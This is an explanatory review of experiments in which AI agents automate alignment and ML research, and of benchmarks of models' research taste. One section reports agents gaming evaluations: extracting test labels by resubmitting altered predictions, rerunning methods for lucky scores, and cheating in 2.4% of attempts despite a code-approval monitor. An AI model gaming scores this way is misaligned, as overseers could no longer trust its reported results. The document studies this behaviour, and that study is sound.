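Agents do much better at research when someone has already turned the question into a score. Anthropic has published two such trials in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It announced the first in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The underlying problem is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor and a larger model takes the place of the smarter system. The small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the researcher looks for a way to train the larger model well in spite of the mistakes. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

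$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's performance, $P_{\text{strong}}$ is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels, and $P_{\text{method}}$ is the larger model's performance with the new method. If these were 60%, 80% and 75%, the score would be 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which models predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents shared their findings and code, and each began with a different, loosely described research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches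 and progressed more slowly.

The comparison favors the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked for a total of 800 hours and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the second trial, which covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, going along with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor for each attempt. To score a method, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap to a perfect result it had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method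 that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would get 0.55 from an ordinary average, but only 0.32 from the geometric mean. An agent therefore gained little by fixing the behaviour in one setting and neglecting the others.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the experimenters then implemented. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%.

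Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas had performed, so they couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. In a separate test that is harder to dismiss, the experimenters started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read a survey of the published literature, so even those that chose their own direction were building on a great deal of human work.

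### Gaming the score and carrying the method elsewhere

In the first trial, the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had included two other tasks, in which the models judged whether answers to mathematics and programming questions were correct. On the mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On the programming task, they ran the code. Both tricks produce good labels, but neither shows how to supervise a smarter system.

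Other tricks exploited the scoring service. An agent could find the correct label for a test example by changing its prediction for that example, resubmitting everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the score rose. Agents could also train the same method many times from different random starting points and keep the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and patching the environment led to new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

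The second trial closed some of these gaps. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, never saw the test examples, and could run their code only after a monitor had approved it. A later review by AI systems found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three for its behaviour. The rate covers only the cheating the reviewers caught, and Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

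A method that agents find without cheating may still work only in the setting where they found it. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and programming. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on programming. They also tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' methods tend to rely on peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with.

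The methods from the second trial transferred better. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. One reason may be that the agents developed them against several benchmarks, since methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. That version finished with an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

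In both trials, people did much of the hard-to-check work before the agents started. They chose the problem, decided how to measure success and tried to foresee how the measure could go wrong. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) are more worried about the parts of alignment research that are hard to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that agents working on those parts could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

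### Scores that call for new ideas

A good score doesn't guarantee progress, even if nobody games it. Much depends on how far an agent can get by making small improvements. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, an online summary, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

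That is a huge improvement in less than a year, but a program that can be made 52 times faster was far from optimal to begin with. On Greenblatt's research task, which was already well optimised, the agents made only days' worth of progress because they were short of ideas, and they also wasted time waiting for many experiments to finish. The two tasks used different models and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the view that agents are much better at applying known improvements than at finding new ones.

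*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares an automated search for research ideas with human results on two tasks. Language models proposed ideas in batches, and a system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment. The models received the results and proposed new ideas that either varied the best ones or departed from them. One task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time. The search reduced the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes. The other task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The search reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course.

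The gap on the first task may already have closed. The company Prime Intellect has since run a large-scale search on the same contest and reports that its agents beat its human baseline (listed in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) explicitly required agents to come up with new ideas. It took five papers recognized at major conferences in 2025, removed each paper's new method, and left the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent had up to 24 hours to devise a better method. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the paper's own solution. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All of these models are now old, and five papers is a small sample.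 The one success suggests that the obstacle was reliability, since the agent was apparently able to come up with a good idea but rarely did.

### Experiment results as a reward

The agents in these trials used scores to guide a search. A company could also train the model by rewarding each idea according to how its experiment turns out. If this worked well, companies could train part of research judgment with ordinary RLVR.

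Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on their two tasks with the same procedure that DeepSeek used for R1. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for the other, and the system carried out all of them. An idea's reward depended on how well the resulting small model performed, and an idea whose code failed earned zero.

Over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343. This was still below the 0.480 scored by the original training program without any new idea, partly because many ideas scored zero. The best score in each round did not clearly improve on either task. On the second task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch were versions of the same two simple changes. By round 68, 119 of the 128 were.

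The zeros help explain this. Ideas that followed a long chain of reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated. The model could therefore raise its average reward by thinking less and repeating something simple that worked. Si and colleagues briefly tried to counteract this, for example by penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gain.

For most work, people want a higher average. In a program, for example, one excellent function doesn't make up for ten broken ones. But a laboratory that tests a hundred ideas can use the best one and discard the others. Suppose one model's ideas always improve training by 1%, while another's do nothing 99 times out of 100 and improve it by 20% the other time. The averages are 1% and 0.2%, so a procedure that raises the average will favour the first model. Yet after a hundred ideas, the second model has a 63% chance ($1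 - 0.99^{100}$) of having found the 20% improvement, and its expected best result is almost 13%.

The second model has this advantage only if the laboratory can test many ideas. If it can test only five, the second model's expected best result falls to just under 1%, about the same as the first model's. The best idea therefore matters most in small experiments, which are also the ones that could supply enough rewards for training, whereas the average idea matters most in full-scale training, because companies can make only a few attempts.

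The result comes from one fairly small model and a standard procedure, and Si and colleagues think a more varied starting model or rewards for exploration might help. They did find better ideas when they searched with stronger models using the same kind of feedback. The experiment shows that making research checkable isn't enough to make RLVR good at it, because the procedure may reward the wrong thing even when every score is accurate.

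### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that had no score. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 for its use of the model and further computing power for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

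Both reviewers rejected the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues give these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research. Two years earlier, only two of Owen's eight interviewees had predicted that agents would implement experiments from written descriptions within five years.

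Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when they had to interpret their results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, once a quick test looked promising. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, mostly with artificial data. It tried no others in the 110 hours left before the original deadline, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both reviewers also complained about badly chosen data and nearly unreadable writing.

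These failures were in planning and interpretation, the two ends of Owen's loop. They happened even though the agents got plenty of criticism. Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its drafts, and over fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues see the AI reviewer as a possible source of rewards, since it seemed better at judging papers than the agents were at writing them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as good at judging them.

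The trial covered only two papers, and the human reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards grand negative conclusions. They had six days, while the original authors had taken months, but both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, though this matters less for scores as low as these than for borderline ones.

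Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about unfamiliar data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, to check whether the setup had caused the earlier poor result. This agent found a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

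The agents that outperformed 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' trial also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain why one group succeeded and the other failed. The successful agents had a score, which the others lacked. Their task was also different, since they had to raise that score by any permitted method. When they tried to stop a model from going along with false beliefs, 98% of their attempts used variations on one published approach. A conference reviewer might have found few of these original either. AI companies may not care about that if known approaches keep improving their models. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of developing leading models depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

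## Research taste and how well models have it

Research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, ideas and experiments before their results are known, was the main thing the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial lacked. Tests of this ability in AI models seem to contradict one another. On one test the best model does better than human experts, and on another almost every model scores at about chance. One reason is that "taste" covers several abilities, and the tests don't all measure the same one.

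### Four abilities with one name

Suppose a laboratory wants to build a language model for Basque, a language with little text online. A researcher there could show taste in four ways:

- Judging proposals: one colleague wants to translate German text into Basque for training, another wants to train on the same Basque text several times, and she has to say which plan is better.
- Predicting results: she estimates how much the model's error will fall if it trains on the text four times instead of once.
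- Choosing among her own experiments: she has thought of five and has computing time for one.
- Finding directions that others will value: she decides to study languages with little text in the first place, and a year later other groups take up the topic.

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A researcher who predicts results perfectly could still spend a year on uninformative experiments. Another might judge her colleagues' plans very well but not come up with any of her own.

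Research taste differs from engineering skill, since an engineer can write flawless code for a pointless experiment. It also differs from originality. Probably nobody has tried sorting Basque documents by their number of vowels, but that doesn't make it a good idea. Training repeatedly on scarce text is an old trick that may be the best thing to try.

### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell which research proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for projects in AI safety, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model taking the test sees two proposals and has to say which one a particular researcher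 scored higher.

The researchers' first scores were almost useless for this purpose, because when one researcher preferred a proposal, others agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, but agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about afterwards. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, required a difference of at least two points between the proposals, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

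Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and all of them were within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60% is weak evidence, because if all 19 models tested had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is about two in five. Fable 5's result is a little more believable because its score depended on how much it reasoned. It scored 48% with little reasoning, and more reasoning helped by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

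The human figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. On an ordinary pair, a researcher would predict a colleague's preference barely better than chance. Two researchers also supplied most of the 92 labels (38 and 27), so a model could have sound judgement and still score badly by disagreeing with them.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with taste. The instructions told both researchers and models to ignore how well a proposal answered the original question, but models often based their choice on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

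The way the proposals were chosen may have made the test harder for models. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, then graded them and kept 20. An agent, with some human guidance, picked three of those. If Claude's grading removed the proposals that a model can recognise as weak, the remaining ones would differ mostly in ways that models miss.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements came from things a conversation can clear up, such as a misread proposal or earlier work that one of them didn't know. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and experiments could settle many of these. But 21% arose because the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and it is hard to see what experiment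 would settle that. The remaining 19% had other causes. So what looks like taste consists partly of predictions that somebody could check and partly of preferences.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Agreement among experts doesn't make them right. Earlier research had found settings in which reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In the study behind *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas of both kinds, and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores:

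| Criterion | Ideas from the model | Ideas from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the model's scored clearly higher on effectiveness than the others, at 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, although that difference was small enough to be chance.

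The reviewers had judged the human ideas fairly well, apart from a moderate fall in the overall score. They went wrong mainly with the model's ideas, perhaps because a model can make a weak idea sound convincing. This casts doubt on the labels in TASTE, which rest on the same kind of judgement, since every proposal came from a model and nobody carried any of them out. The model whose ideas the reviewers misjudged is old by now, so the size of the drop may have changed, but judging an untested idea by its description is still a problem.

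### Predicting results

Predictions are easier to mark than proposals because the experiment gives an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in AI research. For each one, the model could read a description of the task and the planned experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same project and their scores. The error on an experiment is

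$$e = \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{d}\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score, $y$ is the real one, and $d$ is the average change from one experiment to the next earlier in the project. If scores had typically moved by 0.04 and the model's prediction was off by 0.02, the error would be 0.5.

Always predicting that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.61. No forecaster could reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that the lowest possible error is at least 0.21. Models have covered about half the distance from 0.61 to 0.21, and if the trend continues they will have covered 90% of it by late 2030. No human score is available for comparison, so nobody can say whether an experienced researcher would do better than the models.

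In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents predict the results of experiments they had designed. Each agent read one of seven new papers about language processing, searched the literature and proposed five inexpensive experiments. For each experiment, it set a threshold, such as a difference of 5 percentage points between two methods, and gave a probability that the result would pass. Kanke graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25.

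The agents scored 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers for every experiment scored 0.240, so the agents did know something. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well with only the paper and short descriptions of the five experiments, so the agents' reading and searching brought no measurable benefit. Averaging the forecasts of six different models scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents.

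The scores are less useful for judging which model predicts best, because each agent set its own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed only 20% of the time, so always forecasting 20% would score 0.16 on them. Claude Fable 5.1's experiments passed 55% of the time, so always forecasting 55% would score about 0.25. An agent can therefore get a better (lower) score by setting demanding thresholds and predicting failure.

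### Choosing among one's own experiments

Kanke's agents also ranked their five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Six models took part, each working once alone and once as a team of copies. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable its result was, and two other AI judges checked whether it was new.

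Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models were all three, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. "New" mostly means that nobody had published the experiment yet, a standard that is easy to meet when the original paper is only a few weeks old. Reviewing models rated only 73 of the 194 as both non-obvious and going beyond the original paper.

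The agents' rankings were much less impressive. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. It beat the experiment the agent wrote down first by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15, so there is no evidence that the ranking added anything.

The agents mostly ranked experiments in the order they had written them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first. They also favoured experiments whose results were likely to pass the threshold, which happened for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices. The auditors had similar preferences, which may explain much of why the agents did better than a random pick.

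This is weaker evidence against the agents than it may seem. They knew that every experiment would run however they ranked it, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. The auditors saw the results before judging the experiments' value, and two of the three were models that Kanke was also testing. No human ranked or audited anything, and a human researcher might well have written down her best idea first too.

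The trial also shows that taste differs from engineering skill and from originality. The same two models ran all the experiments, so a model with good ideas was not held back by its own bad code. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller models, proposed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the question, against 74% of Sol's. On originality, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, but the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the experiments of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

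### Choosing with a score after every experiment

Results look very different when a model can learn from each experiment before choosing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn's main test has eight research tasks, such as selecting training text for a language model. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the experiment code and reports back. This separates taste from engineering skill more cleanly than a trial in which one agent does everything.

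Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same programming model. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and didn't allow AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. Everyone had 40 hours on one processor, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. They define a model's taste as a "compute multiplier":

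$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{expert}}$ and $C_{\text{model}}$ are the hours of processor time that the expert and the model need to reach the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. By this measure, doubling a researcher's taste is worth as much as doubling their processor time.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with an expert cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's pay.

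Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how quickly each researcher reached them. These grew more slowly than the first measure, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of a recent acceleration. The two trends are compatible because most researchers improve slowly late in a project. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, so a modest gain in the result can appear as a large gain in time.

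Feedback probably explains much of why Opus 5.5 beat experts here, when agents in Kanke's trial, Opus 5.5 among them, couldn't show that their rankings were worth anything. Kanke's agents ranked their experiments once, before seeing any results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a bad choice wastes some processor time, but the agent can see from the score that it was bad and choose better next time. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The tasks are therefore close to the easily checked research in which agents already do well.

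To find out how much the models rely on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks. The models no longer had the examples used for scoring, and they didn't know exactly how the evaluation worked. Both responded sensibly by building their own tests, but their multipliers still fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models' disadvantage is also probably overstated, because the human experts could still see their scores.

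The successful models had no strikingly new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final solutions, and it found none with a major component that was absent from the published literature. It found none among the human solutions either. Of those, 72% combined existing methods, 20% only tuned an existing method, and 8% modified a component. People and models could both do well at these tasks without inventing anything, so the test can't show whether models can invent.

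The experts were still better at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This apparently does limited harm in a 40-hour project with an accurate score, but where results are noisy, a researcher who never repeats an experiment will pursue improvements that don't exist.

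### The next step in real work

Anthropic has compared Claude's judgment with that of its own researchers on real projects. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these, it picked a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models then read the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

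Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results seem much better than those on TASTE, where the best model did far worse than the researchers.

The main reason is that Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, which it acknowledges makes the comparison unequal. A model that wins 51% of the time against known poor choices has not shown that it matches a researcher. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, then, ignoring ties, poor choices would have to make up more than two thirds of all decisions for it to win more often than it loses.

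The two tests also involve different kinds of choice. A model suggesting the next step has a detailed record of what has happened, and often needs only a sensible way to diagnose a fault. A TASTE proposal describes months of future work in a few hundred words, so the model has much less information. The percentages measure different things too. Anthropic's is how often a judge that knows the outcome prefers the model's choice to one person's, while TASTE's is how often the model agrees with a researcher who doesn't know the outcome.

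Using Claude as the judge is a possible weakness, because it might favour suggestions that resemble its own. The low score on strong moments shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude writes, but a milder bias is still possible. The judge also had to predict how untried suggestions would have worked out.

### Finding directions that others will value

In December 2025, researchers tested whether models can recognise work that will become influential. They took 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the papers' core ideas in pairs. The models' rankings bore little resemblance to the citation ranking, and giving the models longer summaries hardly helped. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, and citations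 also depend on things like an author's fame, so the test may be nearly impossible for anyone.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models a more demanding task: coming up with research directions themselves. Agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields, including code generation and machine learning systems, and wrote over 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared these with human papers published in 2026. They summarised each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every human paper, a model checked which parts appeared in at least one of the most similar proposals.

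Rarer matches count for more because each part is weighted by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. For example, a match on the problem has a weight of 2 if a quarter of human papers share their problem with another, and a match on the research plan has a weight of 5 if one in 32 shares its plan. The idea-matching score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that the proposals cover.

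Human papers also score low on this measure, reaching between 10.5% and 13.9% when compared with one another, depending on the field. The models averaged about 18% of this human level. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, with 26%. A wide gap remained even when two models' sets of proposals were enlarged to match the number of human papers.

The models often identified problems that a research community was working on but proposed different solutions from those in the human papers. One human paper dealt with language models made of many specialised parts, called experts, only some of which fit in fast memory. Loading the others takes time, so the paper's method trained the model to keep using the experts already in memory. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next, so that they could be loaded early. That idea is reasonable,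 but it gets no credit for its approach because it differs from the paper's.

This example shows the main difficulty with the measure, which is that matching what a community published is different from being right. A proposal can fail to match because it is bad, ahead of its time, or one of several good solutions. Human authors in 2026 also had an advantage, since a paper from July could build on one from March, whereas the agents could only use literature up to December.

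Zhong and colleagues tried to separate bad proposals from overlooked ones. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the proposals' expected success 15 points below the human papers' when the two matched, and 26 points below when neither had a counterpart. This suggests that the unmatched proposals were generally weaker. But the reviewers correctly suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of proposals, so the blinding mostly failed. The human papers also described research that somebody had finished and thought worth publishing, which must have raised their ratings.

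Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from the reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas but received 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Two measures that put the models in nearly opposite order cannot both be measuring taste. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, so the 18% is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

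### Newer models and more thinking

Whether models' taste seems to be improving depends on the test. Progress is clearest in choosing experiments when the model receives a score after each one, followed by Anthropic's rise from 51% to 64% in five months. Predictions are improving slowly. TASTE shows no clear trend, since Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and scored no better than chance. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer models reached 14%, even though the newer models' training data might have included some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate.

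More thinking helps in some cases. On TASTE, Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.0 chose experiments better as its reasoning increased from low to maximum. They then made it keep thinking while an experiment ran, instead of idling, until the experiment finished or it had written 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its multiplier rose by another 38%, though this could be chance, and the total cost rose by 53%. With the extra time, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early, much as a person with good research habits does.

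The fastest measured progress is in the kind of taste that is easiest to score. Models may be improving faster there, but progress would also be hard to detect on the other tests. TASTE has 92 pairs and experts score only 77% on it, so a model could close a third of the gap between guessing and expert performance and still score within the range of chance. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments, in which case the rapid improvement in that ability would be a by-product of other training.

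## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgment elsewhere

The argument's third premise is that training on mathematics and code also improves a model at things nobody trained it to do. If models are getting better at choosing experiments without direct training, this could explain why. Researchers have tested the premise by training models on checkable tasks and measuring them on other tasks, though mostly with small models, and with chat requests or exam questions rather than research decisions.

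### Toner's two questions

In 2025 Toner argued that AI progress over the next year or two would depend largely on which areas beyond mathematics and code have hard problems whose answers a computer can grade, and on how much improvement in the graded areas spills over into other tasks. She thought that rapid progress required new ways of grading, which would let companies train at a huge scale in more fields, or strong spillover, which would make that unnecessary.

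Her first question is about how easily answers can be checked, which is different from whether a problem has a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A program can easily check whether a poem avoids a forbidden word, even though there is no single right poem.

Companies can also turn open-ended training data into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark, as *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes. But a person or model still has to judge which option is right, and the answer key is only as good as that judgment. Recognising the better of two research plans is also a different skill from thinking of a good one.

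Toner saw some encouraging signs of spillover. Adding code to the pretraining data had made models better at logical problems unrelated to code. Models trained on mathematics and code also learned to notice mistakes and backtrack, and to split a problem into parts, which should both be useful almost anywhere.

Commercial products are weaker evidence, because companies disclose little about how they train them. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, got some strong reviews for work quite unlike mathematics. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade those tasks at scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code meant the model needed only a little practice on them.

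### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained on mathematics with an automatic check differs from a model trained on chat with a learned judge in both its prompts and its reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and gave each run 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure.

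The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came either from checking the final answer against a known one or from a model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without a known answer to compare it with.

The main chat test, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 requests. A separate model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the win rate, adjusted so that longer responses gain no advantage. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems. All scores in this table are percentages.

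| Training prompts | Source of the reward | AlpacaEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 4.3 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 29.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | Learned judge | 34.3 | 78.8 |
| Web questions | Known answers | 35.1 | 77.6 |
| Web questions | Learned judge | 47.8 | 78.6 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Learned judge | 54.0 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Learned judge | 61.2 | 79.2 |

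Training on chat prompts raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on checked problems, although only 4.4% of the prompts were about mathematics and the judge was never shown a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good judge may have learned to prefer correct reasoning. Training on checked problems gave a slightly higher score on the AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests (14.3% against 11.7%).

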